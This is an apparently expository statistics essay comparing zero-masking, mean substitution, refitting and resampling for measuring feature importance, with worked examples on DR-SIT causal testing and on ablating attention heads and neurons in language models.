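Mean substitution has the largest variance, and it has the smallest relative variability only because the formulas treat the fitted model as known. Small fitting errors have little effect on LOCO and GCM in large samples, but they directly change the masked prediction. If an analyst fits the model by least squares on a separate training set of n cases, uncertainty about the slope on x2 adds about 17 to mean substitution's entry of 6 in the last column, raising its relative variability to 23.1, the same as LOCO's.

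What it does save is computation. With 20 features, mean substitution needs one fitted model, LOCO needs 21 and GCM needs 40.

Zheng and Raskutti's main simulations used 20 features, eight of which affected the outcome, and 1,000 cases in each of 100 runs. With gradient-boosted trees and a linear outcome, all the methods performed similarly. The coefficients ranged from 0.01 to 4, and only one pair of features was correlated, at 0.5. This was a mild test, because masking overstates importance by only a third at that correlation.

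In an additive setting, GCM missed the terms 2·x1² and 2·cos(4·x2). Both functions are symmetric around zero, so positive and negative products of errors cancel in the average. With a kernel support vector machine, a flexible model whose predictions depend on all features jointly, mean substitution found most of the relevant features in this setting but also flagged many irrelevant ones. LOCO and GCM gave consistent results. When features interacted strongly, every method missed most of the relevant ones.

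Another simulation raised the correlation between a relevant feature and an irrelevant one to as high as 0.9. GCM found the relevant feature at every correlation, while LOCO made more false discoveries. Zheng and Raskutti left mean substitution out of this comparison, so their simulations don't test it at the correlations where it overstates importance most.

### Which conclusions survive correlation

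In an accurate linear model, masking and refitting agree on whether a coefficient is zero. The masking score βj²·s² is zero only if the coefficient is zero. The same is true of the refit score, as long as the other features can't predict that feature perfectly.

This agreement depends on the fitted coefficients being right. Suppose the true rule is Y = X2, the correlation is 0.9, and a penalised regression splits the weight evenly, giving f = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2. Zero-masking x1 raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.25, so x1 gets a score of 0.20 although its true coefficient is zero.

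Testing whether a coefficient is zero takes more care than comparing scores. When the coefficient is zero, Zheng and Raskutti's variance formulas for LOCO and mean substitution also give zero, so the usual normal approximation can't provide a reliable p-value. Gao and colleagues found that their confidence intervals had poor coverage for irrelevant features, and they suggest that splitting the sample might help. GCM doesn't have this problem in a linear model with noise, because its variance stays positive. In ordinary linear regression, a t-test can directly test whether the coefficient is zero.

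The sizes of the scores do not survive correlation, and sometimes their ranking doesn't either. One of Gao and colleagues' simulations used the outcome 1.5·X1 + 1.2·X2 + X3 plus noise. All features had variance 1, and only X1 and X2 were correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, the formulas give the following scores:

| Feature | Coefficient | Masking score | Refit score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.43 |
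| X2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 0.27 |
| X3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Masking gives the same scores at every correlation and ranks X3 last. Refitting ranks X3 above X2 once the correlation exceeds 0.55, and first once it exceeds 0.75.

Removing both X1 and X2 because of their low refit scores would be a serious mistake. Each scores low because the other can largely replace it, but removing both and refitting raises the loss by 6.93. Zero-masking both raises it by the same amount, because neither is correlated with the remaining feature. Scoring correlated features as a group can therefore make masking and refitting agree, as long as the group is independent of the other features and the model is linear and accurate.

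Gao and colleagues found a similar overstatement in a model of winter precipitation in the southwestern United States. They used simulated climate data and ten indices of ocean temperature, several of which track El Niño and are almost collinear. Mean substitution greatly overstated the importance of two El Niño indices compared with retraining. In a second model with 220 ocean locations as features, mean substitution greatly overstated the loss of accuracy even when they removed only a small share of the locations.

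Using Shapley values for the loss doesn't remove the effect of correlation. If Y = X2, f = x2 and the correlation is 0.9, knowing x1 alone reduces the loss from 1 to 0.19 under conditional averaging. The Shapley values for this reduction are 0.405 for x1, which the model doesn't use, and 0.595 for x2. With zero-masking, they are 0 for x1 and 1 for x2.

A score for a feature the model doesn't use can still help someone looking for causes in the data. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep a few features from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking genes by the average size of their conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal Shapley values.

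## Example: testing the causes of a time series with one fitted model

Angelis and colleagues use the appendix argument discussed earlier to justify DR-SIT, a method for finding the time series that drive a target series Y. In a network of 100 genes, for example, Y might be the activity of one gene and the candidates the activities of the other 99. DR-SIT tests whether each candidate's past helps to predict Y once the past of every other series, including Y itself, is known. If it does, the candidate "Granger-causes" Y, a term named after the economist Clive Granger.

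Granger causality isn't always causation. If a hidden series drives both the candidate and Y, the candidate's past can help to predict Y without affecting it. Angelis and colleagues prove that Granger causality and causation coincide if Y is a function of its causes' past values plus independent noise, no effect runs backwards in time, and Y and the candidates don't affect each other within a single time step. The candidates may still influence each other in loops and share hidden causes. The result also requires that no candidate be an exact function of the others, since a series with an exact copy adds nothing to the prediction.

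Let x1 stand for the recent values of the candidate and x2 for those of all the other series. The two regressions to compare are m(x1, x2), the expected value of Y given everything, and g(x2), the expected value without the candidate. Because the noise is independent, the candidate's past can change only the mean of Y, so comparing means is enough. DR-SIT compares E[Y·m] with E[Y·g]. By the law of total expectation, these equal E[m²] and E[g²], and their difference is

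E[m²] − E[g²] = E[(m − g)²]

This is zero only if the candidate makes no difference to the prediction.

### The statistic is a rise in squared error

Fitted models contain errors, which bias these averages. DR-SIT reduces the bias with double machine learning, a technique that adds a correction term. Each case gets the score

Y·f + α·(Y − f)

where f is the fitted model and α estimates a second function, the Riesz representer. This is the function whose average product with any prediction rule h equals E[Y·h]. Here it is the expected value of Y given the features, which is what f already estimates. Angelis and colleagues therefore train one model and use it for both, and they report that training two copies gives indistinguishable results. Putting f in place of α gives

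Y·f + f·(Y − f) = 2·Y·f − f² = Y² − (Y − f)²

Subtracting the score of the model without the candidate from the score of the full model cancels the Y² and leaves the rise in squared error, which is the loss-based importance of the previous section. For example, if Y is 3, the full model predicts 2.5 and the model without the candidate predicts 2, the scores are 8.75 and 8. Their difference of 0.75 equals the difference between the squared errors, 1 and 0.25.

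The "DR" in the name stands for "doubly robust". The bias of the corrected average is minus the average product of the errors in f and α, so a good estimate of one function can make up for a poor estimate of the other. With one model in both roles, the bias is −ε², where ε is the estimation error, and there is no second estimate to make up for a poor fit. The usual guarantee that the corrected average is normally distributed in large samples then requires ε to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of cases.

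### Masking replaces the refits

Angelis and colleagues split the data at random into five folds, keeping each trajectory (a separate recording of all the series) in one fold. They train a model on four folds, score the cases in the fifth, and repeat this until every fold has served as the test set. This procedure, called cross-fitting, ensures that no model scores its own training data. A paired t-test then divides the average difference in score by its standard error. If the average differs significantly from zero, DR-SIT selects the candidate as a cause.

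Following this procedure literally takes 5 × 100 = 500 training runs for one target gene with 99 candidates and five folds. Zero-masking the candidate's recent values in the full model reduces the number of runs to five. The two regressions mentioned earlier are for f and α. Sharing one model between them leaves one regression per fold.

In the 2023 version of their paper, masking is part of the algorithm. In the 2025 version, the algorithm fits new models for each candidate, and masking appears afterwards as a way to save time. The statistical guarantee applies to the refits. It extends to masking only if the masked prediction approaches the refit target g as the amount of data grows.

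*DRCFS* (Quinzan, Soleymani and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method for data that aren't time series, uses the same statistic without masking. It fits new estimators with each feature left out in turn. It also corrects for testing many features at once with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of selections that are false. DR-SIT's algorithm has no such correction, so with 99 irrelevant candidates and a 5% significance level, even a valid test would select about five of them.

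The printed algorithm in DRCFS subtracts Y·α, but the paper's score function adds it, so anyone implementing the method should check the sign. When one model f fills both roles, the printed version reduces to −f², which does not include the outcome Y.

### If a series has no effect, masking it can be harmless

Suppose Y = X2³ plus noise, and the candidate X1 has mean 50 and correlation 0.9 with X2. The regression function is x2³, which doesn't contain x1, so setting x1 to zero or any other value doesn't change the prediction, even though zero is a poor substitute for X1 by every standard in the earlier sections. The masked prediction, the marginal average, the conditional average and the refit target are all x2³.

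The same holds for any irrelevant series, whatever the correlations or curvature. If a series does have an effect, masking it in the true regression function raises the loss at least as much as refitting would, as the loss decomposition showed. Overstating the increase does no harm when the question is only whether the series has an effect, and it may make a cause easier to detect. Masking therefore gives the right answer for every candidate when it is applied to the true function.

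I think this is a better defence of DR-SIT than the one in the appendix, because it doesn't require linearity, centring or independence. It does require the fitted model to have learned to ignore irrelevant series.

### How ridge regression creates a false cause

Many fitted models don't ignore them, like the penalised regression in the previous section that split its weight between two correlated features. Ridge regression does the same. It minimises the average squared error plus a penalty times the sum of the squared weights. Let Y = X2, where X1 and X2 have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and set the penalty to 0.5. Even with unlimited data, the weights solve

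1.5·w1 + 0.9·w2 = 0.9

0.9·w1 + 1.5·w2 = 1

which gives w1 = 0.3125 and w2 = 0.479. Masking the irrelevant X1 raises the loss from 0.076 to 0.271. A ridge model with the same penalty and only X2 has a weight of 0.667 and a loss of 0.111. Refitting therefore also gives X1 some importance, 0.035, but masking gives it 0.195, more than five times as much.

If Y also contains noise with variance 1, the difference in squared error has a standard deviation of 0.70 per case. With 100 test cases, the t-statistic is about 0.195/0.070 = 2.8, and DR-SIT would select X1 as a cause. With 1,000 cases, the t-statistic would be 8.9, so more data strengthens the wrong conclusion unless the penalty also shrinks.

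A smaller penalty doesn't necessarily help much. With a penalty of 0.1, the weights are 0.225 and 0.725, and masking X1 raises the loss from 0.015 to 0.076.

### The t-test when the model is right

A different problem arises when the model ignores the candidate completely, because every difference in score is then zero and the t-statistic is 0/0. In practice small weights remain, so the differences are tiny but not zero. Angelis and colleagues assume that the difference between the two averages, multiplied by √n, is approximately normal, but this approximation does not hold at zero importance. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) explains that the leading term that would produce the normal distribution vanishes there.

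*Zipper* (2023) contains a simple example, in which the model predicts Y by its mean in the training set. The statistic is then

2·(test mean)·(training mean) − (training mean)²

which is DR-SIT's score, 2·Y·f − f², averaged over the test set. If the true mean is zero and each set has 100 cases with variance 1, both sample means are typically around 0.1. The statistic is therefore around 0.01, ten times smaller than an ordinary average would be. Dividing by an estimated standard error rescales it but doesn't make it normal.

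In a related test of whether a treatment works equally well for everyone, *A Variance-Based Test for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) finds that a statistic with this defect becomes severely conservative, rejecting far less often than its nominal rate. The 2020 framework avoids the problem by evaluating the two models on separate parts of the data. However, in the ridge example with noise, comparing losses on separate halves gives an estimate with about 23 times the variance of the paired comparison. In the treatment test, splitting also introduces a bias that may not disappear in large samples.

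DR-SIT's algorithm also selects a candidate if masking it significantly *lowers* the error. Suppose Y = X2 plus noise, the features are independent, and the model is 0.1·x1 + x2. Masking x1 then improves the predictions, which is a reason to reject x1 as a cause, but the algorithm can select it. A one-sided test that selects a candidate only if masking raises the error avoids this mistake.

### A linear argument for nonlinear models

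The appendix assumes a linear model, but none of the experiments use one. Angelis and colleagues fit a two-layer neural network to their synthetic data and kernel ridge regression with a cubic polynomial kernel to gene data. They describe masking as making a network's sequence-processing layers skip the masked inputs. Kernel regression has no such layers, so the zeros enter its formula as ordinary values.

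In the gene experiments the model sees the last two values of each series, so masking a candidate sets two inputs to zero. Call them u and v. With the other series fixed, the cubic model has the form

f = a + b1·u + b2·v + c1·u² + c2·u·v + c3·v² + d1·u³ + d2·u²·v + d3·u·v² + d4·v³

The a, b and c terms can depend on the other series, while the d terms are constants because the whole polynomial has degree three. Zero-masking leaves only a. If u and v are centred, the marginal average exceeds this by

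c1·Var(u) + c2·Cov(u, v) + c3·Var(v) + d1·E[u³] + d2·E[u²·v] + d3·E[u·v²] + d4·E[v³]

The third moments are zero if u and v are jointly normal, but the variances are not. The covariance can also be large, because successive values of a slowly changing series are similar. If the variance is 1, the correlation between successive values is 0.8 and c2 is 0.5, the product term alone adds 0.4. To get the conditional average, which is the target of a refit, one replaces every moment with its value given the other series and adds b1·E[u | x2] + b2·E[v | x2].

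For an irrelevant series, all the b, c and d terms should be zero, which makes the gap zero too. The test can go wrong if the fit leaves some of them nonzero. This is hard to avoid here because a cubic polynomial in 200 inputs (100 genes at two time steps) has about 1.4 million coefficients, and each fold has roughly 700 training rows. Only the ridge penalty makes the fit possible.

How the penalty affects each term depends on the kernel's scale factor, gamma. Angelis and colleagues report a penalty setting of 1 and a kernel constant of 1 but no gamma. If they kept scikit-learn's default, one over the number of inputs, a coefficient on u² is penalised 200 times as heavily as an equal one on u, and a coefficient on u³ 120,000 times as heavily. The fitted curve may then be close to linear, with small curvature terms. However, the penalty on the linear weights would be about 67, or roughly 0.1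 per training row. For standardised inputs, that matches the second ridge example, in which masking an irrelevant series raised the loss fivefold. Correlation is therefore probably a bigger risk than curvature in this application.

### Scores on the gene networks

DREAM3 is a benchmark of simulated gene activity with five networks of 100 genes each. Each network has 46 trajectories of 21 time steps. Methods are scored by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true link above a randomly chosen pair of unlinked genes. Random guessing scores 0.5.

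The main competing method is Rhino, which uses deep learning. *Rhino* (2022) introduced it together with Rhino+g, a variant that assumes normally distributed noise. Angelis and colleagues suspected the original results were overfitted to the benchmark, so they reran both methods with one group of settings for all five networks. The reruns mostly scored lower than the published results.

| Network | DR-SIT | Rhino, rerun | Rhino, published | Rhino+g, published |
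| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E. coli 1 | 0.704 | 0.671 | 0.685 | 0.673 |
| E. coli 2 | 0.680 | 0.640 | 0.680 | 0.665 |
| Yeast 1 | 0.653 | 0.656 | 0.664 | 0.659 |
| Yeast 2 | 0.585 | 0.565 | 0.585 | 0.598 |
| Yeast 3 | 0.544 | 0.549 | 0.567 | 0.588 |
| Average | 0.633 | 0.616 | 0.636 | 0.637 |

DR-SIT beats the rerun of Rhino on three networks. It beats the published scores of both variants only on E. coli 1, the network Angelis and colleagues used to tune it. I think the methods are about equally accurate, which is still a good result for such a simple model.

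These scores provide little evidence about the t-test, because the AUROC calculation doesn't use it. Angelis and colleagues rank candidates by the standard deviation of the difference in score. In the ridge example with noise, that standard deviation is 0.70 for the irrelevant X1 and 1.17 for the true cause X2. The ranking is correct, even though the t-test would select both with 100 cases.

### Run times and missed causes

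DR-SIT took an average of 57 seconds per network on a desktop processor, and Rhino took 18 minutes 40 seconds on a much more powerful machine with an NVIDIA A100 graphics card. The nearly twentyfold difference is between a kernel regression and a deep network, so it doesn't show how much time masking saves.

DR-SIT's running time grows much more slowly with the number of series than that of PCMCI+, which runs many tests of conditional independence. Going from 10 series to 400 raised DR-SIT's time from 42 seconds to 77, and PCMCI+'s from 4 seconds to about eight hours. DR-SIT's time less than doubled while the number of candidates rose fortyfold, which would be unlikely if it had to train a model for each candidate.

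The synthetic experiments do use the t-test. Each candidate had at least a 50% chance of being a cause. Besides accuracy, Angelis and colleagues report the critical success index (CSI), which is the number of causes found divided by the sum of causes found, causes missed and false selections. If there are no false selections, the CSI is the share of causes found. If, in addition, half the candidates are causes, the accuracy is (1 + CSI)/2. The table compares this value with the reported accuracy for target series without noise.

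| Candidates | Accuracy | CSI | (1 + CSI)/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

With 10 or more candidates, the last column is close to the reported accuracy. This suggests that false selections were rare and that DR-SIT missed more causes as the number of candidates grew, finding only about a third of them at 50. With five candidates, the low accuracy suggests false selections. The calculation is rough because the figures are averages over five runs. At the highest noise level, the accuracy with 50 candidates was 0.64 and the CSI was 0.26, which is also consistent with rare false selections and many missed causes.

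Angelis and colleagues write that their simple network, combined with zero-masking, "dramatically reduces the false positives" of the t-test. They report no figures for this and no experiment that compares masking with refitting. The claim is plausible because two separately trained networks differ in accuracy by chance, and with enough test cases a t-test can detect that difference even if the candidate is irrelevant. Masking keeps the same weights, so it avoids this source of false positives, but the ridge example shows that it can create others.

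The missing comparison would take little computing time for the gene data. The main computation in kernel ridge regression depends only on the inputs, so the same computation can be used for all 100 target genes. Refitting without each gene in turn would take about 500 such computations per network, each with around 700 rows, and an ordinary computer can solve a system of that size in a fraction of a second.

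## Zeroing activations inside a neural network

Researchers who study language models often mask a component inside the network instead of an input. Most of these models are transformers. Each transformer layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Every head and block adds its output, a list of numbers, to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. Ablating a component means replacing its output and letting the later layers run as usual.

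Later layers take a component's output as an input, so zero ablation is a form of zero-masking. It gives the marginal average if the activation has a mean of zero and the prediction is affine in it. But the mean may not be zero, because nobody centres the output of an attention head the way an analyst can centre an input column before fitting a model. For this reason, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call zero an arbitrary value to the model.

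### What zero and mean ablation remove

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, study attention heads that become active when a model learns to reason step by step. They split a head's output on prompt x into its mean over many prompts and its deviation from that mean:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation removes both the mean output μ and the deviation from it, while mean ablation replaces the output with μ and so removes only the deviation. If the later layers are affine in the activation, the two ablated predictions differ by the slope times μ. In the same way, zeroing a raw height also removed the 85 units that an average height contributes.

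Comparing zero with the mean doesn't test for curvature, however. Suppose an activation a is 9 on half of all prompts and 11 on the other half, and a unit in the next layer applies a ReLU to it:

| Next unit | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Average over a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| max(0, a − 8) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| max(0, a − 10) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first unit is linear between 9 and 11, so mean ablation is exact, and zero ablation fails only because the mean of a isn't zero. The second unit has its kink at the mean, and the two ablations give the same wrong result.

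Layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers, does not centre each unit across inputs, because the mean it subtracts is taken over the units within one input. Take a layer with two units that have the values (3, 1) on one input and (5, 1) on another. Subtracting each input's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives (1, −1) both times, so the first unit averages 1 across inputs. Many recent models, including the Llama family, use a variant called RMSNorm, which divides by the root-mean-square without subtracting a mean. In most current designs, normalisation also acts on the total that a component reads, not on the output that it adds.

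### Agreement with a pooled mean

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared zero and mean ablation in seven language models. They used 67 grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. For each phenomenon, they used half of the pairs to find the 1% of units whose activation magnitudes differed most between the two kinds of sentence. They then ablated those units and used the other half to measure how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

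The drops in accuracy under zero ablation and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT2-XL. Mean activations were close to zero in those five models. Kryvosheieva and colleagues report that mean activations in GPT2-XL often differed significantly from zero, and they give no value for Gemma.

The "mean" in this mean ablation is a single number, averaged over all units in all layers. In the five models its absolute value was between about 0.00001 and 0.0001, so mean ablation set the units to almost exactly zero. That made it nearly the same intervention as zero ablation, and the results had to agree. The pooled mean would still be zero if half the units averaged +5 and the other half −5. The correlations are therefore almost no evidence that zero is a safe stand-in for each unit's own mean, even when activations are roughly centred overall.

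The results for randomly chosen units suggest that the pooled mean is a poor replacement where it differs from zero. Averaged over the seven models, ablating a random 1% of units reduced accuracy by 1.68 points with zeros and 5.82 with the pooled mean. If the choice of replacement made no difference in the five models with near-zero means, the extra loss from using the pooled mean in the other two averaged about 14 points. Ablating the selected units reduced accuracy by 7.61 points with zeros and 7.88 with the pooled mean, so the gap between selected and random units was much smaller with the pooled mean.

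Li and Subramani ran a better test, taking a separate mean for each component at each position in the prompt from altered prompts for the same task. Across five models and six tasks, they removed circuits, which are small sets of components thought to produce a behaviour. For circuits of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the accuracy drops under zero ablation and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they selected the neurons.

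These figures compare zero with component-by-component means, and they suggest that the choice often matters little for whole components. But some of the agreement may arise because the model had largely stopped working, so the replacement value could make little difference. With one of the two selection methods, removing a circuit of whole components lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size did, and the gap was over half of the model's original accuracy. A correlation also wouldn't show a constant difference between the accuracy drops under zero and mean replacement.

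### Removing a few attention heads

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that particular skills depend on. They zeroed random subsets of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, measured accuracy on mathematics problems each time, and used a lasso regression to estimate each head's effect. Removing the top five heads had these effects, in percentage points with standard deviations:

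| Benchmark | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −36.3 ± 5.9 |
| Arithmetic | −60.2 ± 4.3 | −55.4 ± 9.4 |
| General language tests | −1.0 ± 0.8 | −1.0 ± 0.5 |

The 4.3-point difference on GSM8K is smaller than the variation between runs. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from losing the heads' responses to the particular problem, not from losing a constant that later layers rely on. Bair and colleagues also gave zeroing a slight advantage by picking the heads that did the most damage when zeroed. They don't say how they calculated the mean.

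Park and colleagues had less success with mean ablation. In a pilot on a small reasoning model, they compared five heads that had emerged during reasoning training with five from the original model. Mean-ablating either set lowered the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 60 to about 50, so the method didn't distinguish the two groups. They chose zero ablation for their main experiments, partly because their prompts varied too much to give a well-matched mean. They describe zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive test of what happens when a group of heads is turned off completely.

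That is a legitimate question, but marginal averaging addresses a different one. If zero ablation separates two groups of heads and mean ablation doesn't, the groups may differ in the constants their heads add to every prompt. Park and colleagues treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

### Ranking heads

The replacement matters more for ranking heads with small effects. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that mentions two people and then repeats one of the names, where the correct continuation is the other name. Earlier research had found three heads that supply this name and eight backup heads that take over if those three fail. Gong and colleagues ranked 141 heads by the size of their ablation effect and used AUROC to measure how well the ranking picked out the eight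 backups. They also tested their own method, which ranks heads by how much that effect grows once the three main heads are removed.

| Replacement | Effect of one head | Growth in effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| One sampled activation | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random normal values | 0.699 | 0.963 |

Here each head's mean is the elementwise average of its output over 96 prompts. Zero ablation gives the worst ranking in both columns, probably because these heads' outputs aren't centred on zero. A head that adds the same thing to every prompt can score highly under zero ablation but has no effect under mean ablation. The choice of replacement matters less for the growth score, which subtracts the effect each head already had.

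The sampled activation did worse than the mean, but this isn't evidence against resampling in general, because Gong and colleagues drew one activation per head and used it throughout. A single draw includes another prompt's deviation from the mean, which adds noise to the ranking.

### When other components compensate

Removing the three main heads from GPT-2 small reduces the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits (the model's scores before it converts them to probabilities), because the backup heads compensate. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

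An affine network can also behave this way, so the behavior doesn't establish curvature. Suppose the main head writes a and the backup writes 1 − a, where a is 1 in the intact model. Removing the main head leaves the total at 1, because the backup then writes 1. Removing the backup alone also changes nothing, because it was writing 0. Removing both lowers the total to 0. Ordinary input features can't compensate like this, because setting one column to zero leaves the other columns unchanged.

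Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found similar compensation in a model he trained with the GPT-2 small architecture. When he zeroed the most important components, the predicted word's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their direct contributions to it. He attributes the shortfall to the remaining components computing something different once the others are zeroed, and this too could happen without curvature.

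Normalisation, however, is not affine. Oskin points out that removing components shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and all the logits inflate together. In the released GPT-2, this effect was strong enough to make the ratio of actual to predicted logit loss negative. He therefore measures the gap between the predicted word's logit and its closest rival's, which doesn't change when every logit rises by the same amount.

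### Keeping a circuit and replacing the rest

An analyst can also test a circuit by keeping it and replacing everything else. Oskin ran this test and the ordinary removal test on the same circuits, with three kinds of replacement:

| Replacement | Removing the circuit changes the prediction | Keeping only the circuit preserves it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Value from another input | 75% | 3% |

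The removal test gives similar results with all three replacements, but the circuit looks far more self-sufficient with zeros than with the other two. The self-sufficiency test replaces almost all of the model's 46,080 components, so small errors in the individual replacements can add up.

Oskin's explanation is that the components mostly lower the logit of the word the model goes on to predict. In this model, the typical downward push is twenty times the net upward push. Setting everything outside the circuit to zero removes the downward push, so the logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

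This is probably only part of the reason. Elsewhere in the paper, Oskin selects components that supply 90% of the net push towards a word. If the circuits in this test were selected the same way, the rest of the model still pushes slightly towards the word, and zeroing the rest removes at least as much support as opposition. Zeroing also removes the support for rival words, whereas means and values from other inputs leave much of it in place. Oskin notes this loss of competition. In 12% of predictions, the model still produced the same word after he zeroed every component at that position.

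Zeros don't distort the results of every test of this kind. Oskin searched for the smallest set of components that could reproduce a prediction. The median size was 16 components when he set the others' outputs to zero, and 18 when he replaced those outputs with a fixed linear map.

### Resampling comes closest to the marginal average

To compute a marginal average inside a network, one takes the component's activations from many other prompts, runs the later layers with each, and averages the outputs. For the second ReLU unit above, resampled values of 9 and 11 give outputs of 0 and 1, which average to the correct value of 0.5. Mean ablation instead averages the activations before running the later layers. Lundberg and Lee justify the same step by assuming linearity. Zero ablation also assumes that the mean is zero.

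None of the experiments above reports an output averaged over many draws, so none measures the curvature gap. The differences between setting activations to zero and setting them to their component-by-component means are evidence about centring. The results for single sampled values reflect both curvature and sampling noise.

To measure the loss of the marginal average, the analyst also has to average the outputs before calculating the error. Suppose the outcome equals an activation with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model outputs that activation. Averaging the output over resampled activations gives a prediction of 0 and a mean squared error of 1. Calculating the error for each draw and then averaging the errors gives 2, because the result also includes the variance of the draws.

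Resampling estimates a different average depending on which prompts supply the activations. Activations from unrelated text give a marginal average over that text. Activations from prompts with the same template keep the features that the template fixes, which moves the result towards a conditional average. In the version of resample ablation that Li and Subramani describe, the activation comes from a single altered copy of the same prompt, so the result shows the effect of one specific change, not an average over the values the activation might have taken.

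## Measure the gap and choose a replacement for zero

Anyone who has the fitted model and a sample of the data can measure the gap between the zero-masked prediction and the marginal average. For one case, the procedure is:

1. Draw K values of the masked feature at random from the data.
2. Put each value into the case, leave the other features unchanged, and run the model.
3. Average the K predictions and subtract the zero-masked prediction. The result estimates the gap.
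4. Divide the standard deviation of the K predictions by √K to get the estimate's sampling error.

If the estimate is smaller than about twice its sampling error, the gap may be zero.

For the quadratic model x1 + 0.5·x1² + x2 with a standard normal X1, the true gap is 0.5. The linear term contributes 1 to the variance of the predictions and the squared term contributes 0.5, so their standard deviation is √1.5 ≈ 1.22. The sampling error is 0.12 with K = 100 draws and 0.012 with K = 10,000. A hundred draws are enough to detect the gap, but the estimate could easily be 0.3 or 0.7.

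The gap matters only relative to the importance score. If x1 = 2 and x2 = 0, the model predicts 4. Zero-masking gives x1 a score of 4 and the marginal average gives it 3.5, a difference that would rarely change a conclusion. If x1 = 0.2, the scores are 0.22 and −0.28, so whether x1 appears to have raised the prediction depends on the method. An analyst needs 1.5/0.05² = 600 draws to reach a sampling error of 0.05, which is small enough to determine the sign here.

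In most models the gap also depends on the other features, so it's worth repeating the check on a few hundred cases and looking at the largest gaps as well as the average. Sampling noise inflates the average squared gap by the variance of the predictions divided by K. With K = 100, the quadratic model's average squared gap would be about 0.265 instead of 0.25. Sampling noise adds the same amount to loss-based importance under squared loss, even if the analyst averages the predictions before computing the error. With K = 10, the loss is 0.15 too high.

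A control variate can reduce the noise without extra model calls. The analyst averages a simple approximation of the model over the same draws and uses the difference between that result and the approximation's known average to correct the estimate. In the quadratic model, x1 is a suitable approximation because its average is zero. If the 100 draws happen to average 0.1, the analyst subtracts 0.1 from the estimated gap. Only the noise from the squared term remains, and the sampling error falls from 0.12 to 0.07. Goldwasser and Hooker apply this technique to Shapley values, using a quadratic approximation for marginal averages and a linear one for conditional averages. In some of their experiments, it removed up to 90% of the sampling variance.

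### Check whether the other features predict the masked one

The sampling check can't detect problems caused by correlation, because it draws values without regard to the other features. An analyst who wants the conditional average should also train a regression to predict the masked feature from the others, and calculate R², the share of variance explained, on held-out data. In the running example at correlation 0.9, R² is 0.81. The regression should be flexible, because a linear one would give an R² of zero for X1 = X2² − 1, even though X2 determines X1 exactly.

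For a linear model with slope b and a centred feature with standard deviation σ, the root-mean-square distance between the zero-masked prediction and the conditional average is |b|·σ·√R². When R² is only 0.05, this distance is 22% of |b|·σ, but zero-masking overstates the feature's loss-based importance by only 5%, because it inflates that importance by a factor of 1/(1 − R²). A weak correlation can therefore be harmless when ranking features but still matter when explaining a single prediction.

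If R² is zero, the marginal and conditional averages agree for models that are affine in the feature, but they can still differ for curved ones. In the earlier coin-toss example, where X1 is either X2 or −X2, R² is zero, but if X2 is standard normal and the model is x1², the marginal average is 1 and the conditional average is x2². A stricter test is to shuffle the feature's column in a copy of the data and train a classifier to distinguish real rows from shuffled ones. If a good classifier does no better than guessing on new rows, any dependence is probably weak.

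A high R² doesn't change the target for someone who wants the marginal average, but it is a sign that zero-masking and marginal sampling both run the model on unusual inputs.

### Use the mean, or average over the feature's values

Replacing zero with the feature's mean is the remedy that takes the least computation, but it corrects only the error caused by the mean not being zero. Any remaining gap comes from the model's curvature in that feature, and marginal sampling corrects that too. An analyst who has run the sampling check already has the average prediction and can report it instead of the masked prediction.

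Averaging over a feature doesn't always require random draws. If 30% of patients have diabetes, the exact marginal average is 0.7 times the prediction without diabetes plus 0.3 times the prediction with it, which takes two model calls. For a continuous feature, evenly spaced percentiles often work better than the same number of random values. In the quadratic model, using ten values, from the 5th percentile to the 95th in steps of 10, gives a gap of 0.44, whereas ten random draws would have a sampling error of 0.39. The percentiles slightly understate the gap here because they leave out the most extreme values, and the error can be larger in models whose predictions change sharply at those values.

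### Draw values that fit the other features

Conditional sampling also corrects the error from dependence between features. A simple version for tabular data predicts the masked feature from the others, then adds a prediction error drawn at random from other rows. In the quadratic model at correlation 0.9, using only the predicted value leaves a gap of 0.095, which adding these errors and averaging the model's outputs closes. This works only if the prediction errors have about the same distribution for all values of the other features.

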